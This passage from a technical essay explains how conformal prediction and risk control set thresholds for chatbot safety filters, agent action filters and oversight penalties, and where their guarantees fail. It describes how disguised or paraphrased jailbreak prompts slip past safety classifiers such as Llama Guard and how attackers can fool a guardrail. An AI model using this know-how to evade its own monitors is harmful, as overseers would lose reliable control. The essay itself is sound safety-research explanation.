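In the common version, *split* conformal prediction, the developer trains a scoring model on one part of the data and calibrates the threshold on another. The chatbot filter shows how it works. Suppose the company has collected 99 harmful requests and is willing to miss 10% of such requests. Give each request an innocence score, which is 100 minus its danger score. The company then does three things:

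1. It computes the innocence scores of the 99 harmful requests.
2. It sorts them from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, and from then on blocks every request with an innocence score at or below it.

The next harmful request now has at least a 90% chance of being blocked. If it and the other 99 are exchangeable, it is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places when they are ordered from lowest to highest score. It has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90 places. There, at most 89 of the old scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest old score, and the filter blocks it. Ties can only raise the chance of blocking, since the filter also blocks requests that score exactly at the threshold.

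For n calibration cases and a target error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, also give a limit in the other direction. Without ties, the chance of a correct result is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the rule is hardly more cautious than it needs to be.

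The n + 1 makes a small difference to the original filter, which the company calibrated on 1,000 harmful requests with a 2% target. The formula gives k = 981, but only 980 of the requests had a danger score of 70 or more, so the company has to lower its threshold from 70 to the 981st-highest score.

The proof does not depend on how the scores are computed. If the score were a random number, the guarantee would still hold, and the filter would block about 90% of both harmful and harmless requests. A better score reduces the number of harmless requests blocked but does not change the guarantee.

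Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it may sound. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the example of a developer who picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and lets each one spend a whole conversation trying to break a model. The messages within a conversation depend on one another, but the conversations are exchangeable, which is enough for the guarantee to cover the next attacker from that pool. It doesn't cover someone outside the pool or someone who has already studied the filter.

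### Losses of different sizes

A filter can fail in ways that are not equally bad. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the error rate with an expected loss. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i at setting λ. It must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The developer picks the least cautious λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

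The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof compares the developer with an oracle who knows the next case's losses and picks the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the oracle's setting is at most α. The developer doesn't know the next case's loss and assumes the worst possible value, 1, so the developer's setting is at least as cautious as the oracle's.

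If a dangerous answer counts as a loss of 1 and a rude poem as 0.1, the company with 1,000 calibration requests and a 2% target can accept a total loss of 19.02. That allows, for example, 10 dangerous answers and 90 rude poems. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) notes that the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction when every loss is 0 or 1.

### Rare harms and averages

Suppose the company wants to miss at most 1 harmful request in 1,000. With 998 calibration requests, k = ⌈999 × 0.999⌉ = 999, but there is no 999th score, so only a threshold that blocks everything satisfies the guarantee. With 999 requests, k is also 999, so the threshold is the score of the most innocent-looking harmful request in the sample. Ray describes the same limit for AI agents, where conformal calibration amounts to blocking every action if the target is below about 1/(n + 1).

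Those 999 requests all have to be harmful, and someone has to label them. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the company would have to search about 100 million real requests to find enough. It will almost certainly write its own harmful requests instead, or pay people to attack the model. So when harms are rare, developers depend on stand-in data, for which exchangeability is hardest to defend.

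The company could get around the shortage by counting misses as a share of all requests, including harmless ones. But then even a filter that blocks nothing would meet the target, because only 1 request in 100,000 was harmful.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, as the example of the ten companies showed. With 99 independent requests and a 10% target, the true miss rate is above 10% for nearly half of all samples and above 15% for about 6%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare this guarantee with a stricter version of risk control in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. The stricter version keeps the true miss rate within the target for all but a chosen fraction of samples. To be 95% sure of missing at most 10%, the company would have to move its threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter version when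 a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough data.

The guarantee also does not hold for each user or group separately. Suppose 95% of harmful requests are in English, and the filter misses 1% of those and 21% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 2%, which meets a 2% target. The company can calibrate the filter for each language, but each language then needs its own calibration set, with at least 999 harmful requests for a target miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

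### Losing exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when the new case differs from the old ones. Their bound uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let Z be the whole sequence of cases, ending with the new one, and Zⁱ the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The developer may also give each old case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The chance of a correct result then falls below 1 − α by at most

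Σᵢ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

where d is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and so is the loss. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the result from error rates to expected losses.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which calibrates an email filter so that it rarely stops legitimate mail, uses a simpler form. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the distribution in use is at distance ε from it, the error rate is at most α + ε.

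This bound is too loose to be useful for the chatbot filter. When attackers disguised their requests, misses at a threshold of 70 rose from 2% to 18%, so ε is at least 16 percentage points. However small α is, the bound therefore can't guarantee a miss rate below 16%, far above the 2% target. A threshold of 55 does meet the target, but the company can't learn that from the bound. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the bound is useful only if the distribution changes by less than 0.1 percentage points.

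Giving recent data more weight helps with gradual change. On a record of electricity use in Australia, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal intervals fell well below their 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed close to it. The weighting also limits how high the target can be. If each case counts for 1% less than the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 99, however long the record is, so the method can't support a coverage target above 99%.

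A launch is a sudden change, and every calibration case dates from before it, so weighting cases by age can't help until new data arrive. Barber and colleagues note that their bound is meaningless if the distances are large, and that anyone using the weighted method implicitly assumes they are small. They add that rough knowledge, such as expecting slow drift, is usually enough to choose the weights.

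### Reweighting the calibration data

A developer who knows exactly how the inputs will change can correct for the change. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this under *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. If 10% of the company's test requests were in Spanish and half of its deployment requests will be, each Spanish test request counts five times and every other test request counts 0.56 times.

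The company still has to know that half of the real requests will be in Spanish. It can estimate this without labels, but only from real traffic, which it doesn't have before launch. Reweighting also can't make up for requests that the calibration set lacks. If no test request uses the attackers' disguise, the company has no examples of it to weight more heavily.

Estimating the weights is difficult even with deployment traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated them for four classifiers, including Llama Guard, a widely used model that rates text as safe or unsafe. The method produces a set of possible labels, which was meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. For Llama Guard, it did so 89% of the time on prompts like the calibration data, but only 17.5% of the time on paraphrased harmful prompts. Reweighting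 raised the latter figure to only 19%.

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers because a simple statistical model could tell the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so every old prompt got the same minimum weight. When Leong compressed each prompt's representation to 32 numbers before reweighting, coverage on a set of public jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

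The drop to 17.5% exaggerates the effect of rewording because the prompts also changed from all harmless in calibration to all harmful, which violates the covariate shift assumption. The failure of the weights is more informative because it came without warning.

### Protecting against every shift within a radius

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, don't try to identify the shift. The user picks a radius ρ, and the method finds a threshold that meets the target for every distribution within that distance of the calibration data. They allow several measures of distance. With one of them, half the average squared amount by which the ratio of new to old probability differs from 1, the formula is short. A filter that misses a share m of requests like those in calibration will miss at most

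m + √(2ρ m(1 − m))

of the requests in any deployment within the radius. Setting this equal to 2% gives the share that the company's filter may miss in calibration:

| Radius ρ | Misses allowed per 1,000 calibration requests |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 14.6 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 |

The attackers' disguise corresponds to a radius of at least 0.65. A company that somehow knew this could allow only 0.3 misses per 1,000. With 1,000 calibration requests, it would have to block everything, and it would need about 3,400 to let any request through. Yet a threshold of 55, which misses 4 per 1,000 in testing, is enough against this disguise. The robust method is more cautious because it covers every shift of the same size, including one where attackers mainly use the wordings the filter handles worst.

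The radius ρ is a new conservatism parameter. The guarantee holds if ρ is at least as large as the real shift, and the size of that shift depends on conditions in deployment. The second premise of the circular argument is therefore true of this method, as it was of SafeOpt with its bound B. The company is worse off than SafeOpt's user in one respect. That user's measurements could show that B was too small, but calibration data contain no cases from deployment, so on their own they can't rule out any radius.

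One could reply that developers have seen shifts before and can estimate the next one. Some shift is certainly normal. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks using the original procedures. The accuracy of published models dropped by 3–15% on one benchmark and by more than 11% on the other.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from variation within the calibration data. They look for sizeable subgroups on which the model does badly and make the radius large enough to protect them. The idea is that if every subgroup is safe, any new mixture of them is too. They call this approach well motivated "but still heuristic". It suits a filter whose users may shift from one known kind of attack to another, but the reasoning doesn't cover a new kind of attack, which is not a mixture of old ones.

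The company can also estimate the radius from past launches. Suppose it has launched 19 filters and measured the shift after each one. If the next launch is exchangeable with those, the rank argument applies to launches as it did to requests. The company can then use the largest past shift as its radius, and the next shift has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

Setting the radius from past shifts works well for routine updates, such as a spam filter that gets a new version every month. It doesn't help with a first launch, and the 19 earlier filters had to go into use before anyone knew the radius. The launches also have to be alike, so past shifts are least informative about the launches that differ most from earlier ones. A chatbot that can give more dangerous help, for example, is likely to attract more determined attackers than its predecessors did. And to measure each past shift,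 the company must find the harmful requests that its filters missed.

### Filters for language models

Several groups have recently used these methods to set safety thresholds for language models. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem built Conf-Guard, a filter that scores a conversation after every turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. To get calibration data, they had one language model attack another using 13 strategies from the research literature. In the main experiment they calibrated on 416 malicious conversations and tried the whole range of targets. They repeated the test for 78 combinations of dataset, setting and underlying classifier, and found no violation of the guarantee on new conversations of the same kind, apart from dips due to chance.

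They also found that the guarantee holds with as few as 15 calibration conversations, and recommend the method to developers who have few examples of attacks. The guarantee does hold, but with 15 conversations the strongest one possible without blocking everything is that 15/16 of attacks, or about 94%, will be stopped. With 60 conversations, this rises to about 98%.

The filter's usefulness depends heavily on the attacks. When it was allowed to interrupt 5% of harmless conversations, it let through 3.4% of successful attacks in one machine-generated dataset and 47.2% in a dataset built from human attackers' prompts.

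The paper tested the method under shift by calibrating on some of the strategies and testing on others. The guarantee still held in most but not all cases. This is encouraging, but the shift was probably mild, because the new strategies came from the same body of published work and nobody had designed them to beat this filter. The paper lists the constant invention of new jailbreaks as a main limitation.

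*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an AI agent that operates a smartphone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke, and the agent performs it only if the score is below the calibrated threshold. With a pool of 1,075 actions, harm stayed well within the 5% target.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper claims. The paper states that a target of 1% means at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula averages over all the actions the agent proposes, including those the filter stops. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 400, of which 10 are harmful, the formula gives a rate of 1%, although 2.5% of the actions carried out were harmful.

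Feng and colleagues also tested the system on 150 harmful tasks that people wrote separately from the calibration data. The harm rate was 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent without the filter. But the guarded agent responded appropriately on 80% of tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM. Both harm rates would meet a 5% target, because the guarantee only caps the harm rate and doesn't ensure that the filter lowers it.

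Conformal methods also assume that the calibration labels are correct. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) measures harm by the probability of "unsafe" from the same guardrail model that controls the output. The resulting bound limits how often the guardrail flags outputs as unsafe. If attackers fool the guardrail, the bound doesn't count the harmful outputs it misses.

Some developers calibrate for false alarms instead, since harmless conversations are much easier to collect. Schirmer and colleagues did this with Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The false-alarm rate stayed within every target they tried, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. However, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that real chatbot traffic can differ so much from curated harmless prompts that the same threshold gives a very different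 false-alarm rate.

A score that stays reliable under shift with one scoring model may not do so with another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters that remove false claims from a model's answers. One family of scores seemed to withstand a change of dataset when the language model Qwen3-4B did the scoring, but it did worse when Llama-3.2-3B did. A developer who changes the scoring model would therefore have to repeat the test, and before the first launch there is no deployment data to use for it.

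## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

The radius of a robust conformal method is a guess about how much conditions will change after launch. When the change comes from the system itself, as when a company replaces an old chatbot with a new one, the company can calculate the change instead of guessing.

### Reweighting the old system's records

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a health chatbot can answer a question with general information (action A) or with personal advice (action B). The old policy, the safe baseline, gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A new policy, trained to be more helpful, gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. General information never causes harm and personal advice causes harm 20% of the time, so the risk of harm is 2% under the old policy and 14% under the new one.

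The company doesn't know the 20% figure. It does have records of 1,000 answers from the old chatbot, of which 900 were A and 100 were B, and 20 of the B answers caused harm. *Importance weighting* counts each record in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take the same action. Each B record counts 0.7/0.1 = 7 times and each A record counts a third of a time. The 20 harmful answers then count as 140 out of 1,000, which gives the correct risk of 14%. In general,

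E_new[ℓ(x, a)] = E_old[ (π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)) · ℓ(x, a) ]

where x is the situation, a is the action, ℓ is the loss, and π_new and π_old are the two policies. This is the correction for covariate shift again, with weights that the company can calculate from the two policies.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. The standard error of the new policy's estimated risk is about 3 percentage points, seven times the old policy's. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require more calibration data, and that capping them reduces the noise but generally biases the estimate. If the company capped each record's weight at 2, for example, it would estimate the new policy's risk at 4% instead of 14%.

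### Why picking the boldest safe-looking policy goes wrong

Developers usually have many candidate policies. If they estimate the risk of each one and deploy the boldest whose estimate is below the risk tolerance α, they are more likely to choose a policy whose risk they have underestimated.

Suppose α is 10% and the company has ten candidates, each with a true risk of 12%. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, each candidate has a 16% chance of appearing safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate appears safe is 82%. Estimates from the same records would have related errors, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the bias. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues add that it gets worse over repeated rounds, because each bold choice moves the system towards actions for which its estimates are less reliable.

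Choosing a policy from the data also makes future cases depend on past ones. Fannjiang and colleagues formalised this in 2022 as *feedback covariate shift*, a covariate shift in which the new distribution depends on past data. Their method and its successors give valid error rates for a policy the developer has already fixed, but the guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses those error rates to pick the policy.

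The company could set aside fresh records to test its final choice. That removes the bias but leaves less data for training and selection. If the chosen policy fails the test, the company needs another fresh set.

### Capping the ratio

*Conformal policy control*, the method of Prinster and colleagues, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It mixes the old and new policies by capping the ratio between them at a number β:

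π_β(a | x) = min( π_new(a | x), β · π_old(a | x) ) / ψ(β)

ψ(β) is the sum of the capped probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1 again. With β = 2, the chatbot can give action B a probability of at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Action A keeps its 0.3, since its cap is 1.8. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives final probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and a risk of 8%.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Final ratio for B | Risk |
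| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 7 | 14% |

β is the conservatism parameter, and a lower value is more cautious. It is easy to misread. With β = 2, the chatbot gives personal advice four times as often as before, because dividing by 0.5 doubles the capped ratio. Someone who took β = 2 to mean "at most twice as often" would expect half as much personal advice as users actually get.

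The company can use the capped policy without retraining anything. It can draft an answer with the new policy and keep it with probability min(1, β · π_old/π_new), otherwise discarding it and drafting another. With β = 2, it keeps every A and two in seven Bs, so it discards half of all drafts. The cap also limits the weights without the bias that truncation causes, because the company changes the chatbot's behaviour and then estimates the risk of the new behaviour.

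### Choosing β

The calibration runs from cautious to bold:

1. Start with a β so small that the capped policy is the same as the old one.
2. Give each old record i the weight wᵢ = π_β/π_old for its action. Let w_max be the largest weight that any possible action could have.
3. Compute the adjusted risk, (Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max·M) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max), where M is the largest possible loss.
4. If the adjusted risk is at most α, raise β a little and repeat from step 2. Otherwise stop, and deploy the policy with the last β that passed.

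The term w_max·M treats the next case as the worst possible one, as in conformal risk control. But here a more cautious setting can increase the loss, because as the policy gets bolder, it might replace one risky action with a safer one and then introduce another risky one. Stopping at the first failure ensures that every β on the list more cautious than the chosen one has also passed.

With α = 10% and the 1,000 records above, the search stops at a β of about 2.75. The chatbot then gives personal advice 48% of the time, with a true risk of 9.6%. The method is more conservative when there is less evidence. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the search stops at a β of about 1.58, and the true risk is 6.9%.

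A strict target requires many more records. To make personal advice four times as common with a target of 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 4,000 records without a single harmful answer. But these can be ordinary conversations, whereas the chatbot filter needed hundreds of examples of rare attacks.

### The guarantee and its stability term

If the old policy's risk is at most α and the weights are exact, the expected loss on the next case satisfies

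E[L] ≤ α + max(α, M − α) · ε

The extra term is there because β depends on the calibration records. Swapping the next case with one of those records could change β, so the cases are not fully interchangeable even after reweighting. The number ε limits this effect by bounding the average of |β′ − β″| / min(β′, β″), where β′ and β″ are the values the search gives when it leaves out one case and when it leaves out another.

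In the chatbot example, changing one of the 20 harmful records to a harmless one raises β by 10%, from 2.75 to 3.03. Most swaps replace one harmless record with another and barely change β, so the average change is much smaller. If ε is 1%, the bound on the risk is 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%. If ε is 5%, the bound is 14.5%, which is higher than the risk of the new policy with no cap.

The method therefore guarantees the target α only up to a term that the developer has to estimate. Prinster and colleagues show how to compensate by aiming for a slightly lower α in a related method that calibrates a threshold, and they expect a similar correction to work for policies.

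The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β, and the cap ensures that it does. Multiplying β by 1.5 changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of 1.5. This is an advantage over SafeOpt, whose guarantee depends on the smoothness of an unknown function, because the company can check the smoothness of its own policy.

Computing the exact weights is a bigger practical difficulty. Once the records come from several rounds, each under a different policy, it requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by treating all the past policies as one average policy, and they estimate w_max from a sample of actions. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these approximations, so the experiments have to show whether they work.

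### Three experiments

The experiment closest to the health chatbot tests the related threshold method, not the policy cap, on about 4,900 medical questions. Like the cap, this method searches from cautious settings to bold ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The method removes claims below a confidence threshold to limit the share of remaining claims that are false. Raising the threshold can increase that share. For example, if an answer has ten claims, two of them false, and a stricter threshold removes five true ones, the false share rises from 20% to 40%.

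Prinster and colleagues tried 20 targets for the false share, between 0.5% and 10%. The average false share was at or below the target every time. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. The theorem for this method doesn't guarantee that the false share will stay within the target, because it assumes that the loss changes smoothly, and the false share jumps whenever a claim drops out. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers, so the results are only as reliable as its judgements.

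The policy cap itself was tested on active learning, where a model chooses the data it learns from. The model started with 48 records from a region where most met a constraint, then favored records it was uncertain about, which often broke the constraint. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% target on three datasets, covering robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The model's predictions still improved, and in some cases became more accurate than without the cap.

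In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for protein design. Some sequences were infeasible, the equivalent of a protein that cells can't produce. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without the cap. Prinster and colleagues could control that share by applying the cap, and the search found slightly better sequences at some targets because it wasted fewer attempts.

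Those targets were above 60%, however. A laboratory may accept discarding most of its proposals, but no one would release a health chatbot with targets that high. The constraints in both tests of the cap were also artificial. The experiments show that the approximate weights can work at loose targets, but not how well they work when α is 1 in 1,000.

### What the old records must contain

Prinster and colleagues accept any baseline whose risk is at most α, including a previous deployment or even a random policy. This requirement is reasonable for an update to an established product, but a company releasing its first chatbot has no previous deployment to use as the baseline.

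The records must also show the harm that occurred. Suppose the company noticed only half the harm from personal advice, so that the true rate is 40%. Calibration would still stop at a β of 2.75, but the actual risk would be 19%. Reweighting can't correct this, because a harm that nobody recorded has a loss of zero whatever its weight.

The two policies also have to overlap, meaning that any action possible under one is possible under the other. If the old policy never takes an action, the action's cap is β × 0 = 0, so the capped policy never takes it either. This is safe but rules out all new behaviour. The method works best on rare actions. Suppose the old chatbot took some third action once in 10,000 answers, the new one would take it half the time, and it doesn't appear in the 1,000 records. With α = 10%, w_max grows so quickly that the search stops when the chatbot takes this action about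 1.1% of the time, so the risk would be about the same even if the action always caused harm.

Overlap is a bigger problem for long texts because small differences multiply. If a new language model makes each of the 200 words in an answer 5% more likely than the old model did, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. With β = 10, the company would keep about one such draft in 1,700. The deployed chatbot would then mostly give answers that the old model was already likely to give. The 32-symbol sequences in the experiment are too short to show how serious this is.

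Finally, the company needs the actual probabilities. It has them for its own models, but not for a doctor whose decisions the chatbot is replacing. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows the effect of not having them in a related problem, deciding whom to treat while limiting the share of people who do worse than they would have without treatment. In a randomised experiment, the researchers set the probability of treatment themselves, and the method keeps the harm rate within its target at any sample size. With ordinary medical records, they have to estimate that probability, and the harm rate may exceed the target. The excess is certain to vanish only as the data grow, and only if the estimated probabilities or the model of outcomes become accurate.

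### When people respond to the new policy

Importance weighting fails if people change their behavior in response to the new policy, as attackers do with a new filter. Suppose people learn that the chatbot now gives personal advice and start asking it about more dangerous problems, so that advice causes harm 40% of the time instead of 20%. With β = 2, the company still estimates a risk of 8%, but the real risk is 16%.

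In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues formulated this problem in general terms and called it *performative prediction*. In their framework, each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once people respond to it. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. A developer can try to reach such a model by repeatedly deploying, collecting new data and retraining. How well this works depends on the *sensitivity* of the environment, which is how far D(θ) can move when the model changes by a given amount.

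Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, use the same idea to set a threshold safely. A bank starts with a threshold λ so strict that it approves no loans automatically. After each round it moves to the lowest λ for which

estimated loss + c + τ · (λ_old − λ) ≤ α

where c allows for sampling error and τ allows for people's response to the change. If τ is at least as large as the sensitivity γ, then with high probability the risk stays within α at every round.

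The size of each step depends heavily on τ. When α is 0.3 and c is 0.03, even a bank whose records show no losses can lower its threshold in the first round by at most 0.20 if τ is 1.38, or 0.54 if τ is 0.5. τ is therefore another conservatism parameter, and its correct value depends on how applicants will behave. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is "typically unknown" and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. The same circularity arises here, because choosing a safe step requires knowing γ, which only deployment reveals.

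They tested the method on real credit data with simulated applicants, who lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to win approval. The method kept the risk within its target when τ was above γ, and for some smaller values of τ, including 0.5. But they could check that γ was at most 1.38 because they had programmed the applicants' response, whereas a real bank would have to change its threshold to check this.

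High sensitivity can also make the problem unsolvable. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers conformal guarantees that hold once a system has reached a stable state. Sensitivity is measured by a number L, such that the total variation distance between two data distributions is at most L times the distance between the models that produced them. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the target error rate and a useful prediction in every environment with that sensitivity, however much data it collects. This is a worst-case result, so a method may still work in a particular environment, but the developer can't rely on that in advance.

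When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². This is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9, because feedback magnifies small errors. If the outcome rises by L for each unit that the prediction rises, then two environments that differ by 1 percentage point at any fixed prediction end up 1/(1 − L) points apart once the system settles, which is 10 points at L = 0.9.

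A bank could use knowledge of its market to bound L, just as knowledge of a machine can support a slope bound in LoSBO. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 1 and the bank moves its cut-off. Only applicants between the old and new cut-offs get a different decision, so L is at most the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance of default by 10 percentage points and the density is never above 3, L is at most 0.3, and the bank needs about twice as much data as it would without feedback.

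Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated borrowers who adjust their applications in response to a credit model. As the borrowers manipulated their data more, the coverage of prediction intervals calibrated on historical data fell well below the 90% target. A method that retrained repeatedly and then calibrated on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider. That fresh data came from deploying the new models. The method's guarantee applies only to the state the system eventually reaches, so it doesn't cover people affected before then.

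## Adjusting the margin during deployment

A bank that wants to move its loan threshold safely has to know in advance how applicants will react. It could instead start with any threshold and adjust it after every outcome. The standard rule for doing this is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where λₜ is the conservatism parameter in round t, ℓₜ is the loss in that round (between 0 and 1), α is the risk tolerance and η is a step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a harmful outcome (ℓₜ = 1) raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005.

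The rule gives a long-run guarantee without any assumption about how cases arise. The cases can change over time, depend on one another, or come from attackers who study the system and adapt to it.

### From forecasts to decisions

Gibbs and Candès introduced the rule for forecasts in 2021 and called it *adaptive conformal inference*. Suppose an electricity company wants its forecast ranges to contain the actual demand 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction computes every range for an error rate of 10%, while adaptive conformal inference starts at 10% and adjusts the rate after each outcome. With a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.1 points. If the rate falls to zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and is certain to contain the actual demand, so the method works without exchangeability.

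*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to decisions instead of forecasts. It tests the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy pedestrian area, with the pedestrians' movements taken from recorded video. Here λ is the weight the robot's planner puts on keeping away from people, and the target is an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

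They compared this with a planner that used adaptive conformal inference. That planner widened its forecasts after any bad prediction, even one about a pedestrian far from the robot, and often left the robot no safe path. The robot took 25 to 27 seconds to cross. When λ was adjusted directly, it took 16 to 20 seconds, because only people near the robot affected the loss.

The experiment covers a single scene, but it shows that keeping a large average distance does not rule out collisions. With the smallest step size, the robot kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above its target, and still collided with someone. It had no collisions with three larger step sizes, which raised λ fast enough when people came close.

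Papers use different sign conventions for λ. Lekeufack and colleagues use a larger λ for bolder decisions, so their rule adds η(α − ℓₜ), but they reverse the convention for the robot. Overman and Bayati use a larger λ for more caution, as in the equation above. An engineer who copied the update from one paper into the other's system would make that system's decisions bolder after every failure.

Zhang and colleagues brought online calibration to Bayesian optimization with SAFE-BOCP. It uses the result of each trial to recalibrate its uncertainty intervals, whereas SafeOpt relies on a known RKHS norm. If measurements have no noise, the share of unsafe trials stays at or below α however sharply the function varies. A doctor who plans 20 trials of a brain stimulator with α = 10% would then apply at most two painful currents.

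With noisy measurements, an unsafe trial can look safe, so the algorithm adds caution to keep the share of unsafe trials within α with probability at least 1 − δ. The doctor still needs one current known to be safe and a bound on how likely large measurement errors are. Not having to guess a norm may justify two brief moments of pain, but it would not justify two seizures.

### A penalty for departing from the baseline

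Overman and Bayati use the rule to decide how much weight an AI agent must give its overseers' concerns. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, builds on *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020 to stop agents from causing side effects.

In the 2020 method, the designer lists some auxiliary goals. For each goal, the agent computes how well it could pursue that goal after taking an action and after taking the baseline action instead. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also affects the things people care about. Gains count as well as losses, so acquiring new abilities also increases the penalty.

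The designer has to fix the weight λ on this penalty by hand, and no theorem connects a given weight to a rate of harm. Computing the differences also requires the best possible strategy for every auxiliary goal, which is impractical for a language model. Overman and Bayati replace those computations with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models or any other source of numbers. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

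U(a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U(a) is the action's value to the agent, qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for it, and a₀ is the baseline.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's shared drive, and two overseers score its options for safety from 0 to 10. With invented figures:

| Option | Value to the agent | Overseers' scores | Penalty | Chosen when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the files alone (baseline) | 2 | 9 and 9 | 0 | λ is 1 or more |
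| Archive old files | 4 | 8 and 8 | 2 | λ is between 0.45 and 1 |
| Delete old files | 9 | 3 and 2 | 13 | λ is below 0.45 |

The overseers only have to score harmful actions differently from the baseline, not agree on the best action or understand the agent's plan. If both gave deletion an 8, its penalty would be 2, and the agent would keep deleting files until λ reached 3.5. The right λ therefore depends on how good the overseers are and on the situations that come up in use, which is the second premise of the circular argument.

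### How much harm the rule allows

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Number the rounds from 0 to t. When we add the t + 1 updates, the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

λₜ₊₁ − λ₀ = η[(ℓ₀ − α) + (ℓ₁ − α) + … + (ℓₜ − α)]

Dividing both sides by η(t + 1) and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η(t + 1))

The average loss can therefore exceed α only if λ has risen since the start. It remains to show that λ can't rise forever. Let λ̄ be the level at and above which the system always takes the safe baseline. In the example, λ̄ is 1. If λ is at least λ̄, the loss is zero and λ falls. So λ can rise only from below λ̄, and by at most η at a time. If it starts no higher than λ̄ + η, it never exceeds λ̄ + η, and

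average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

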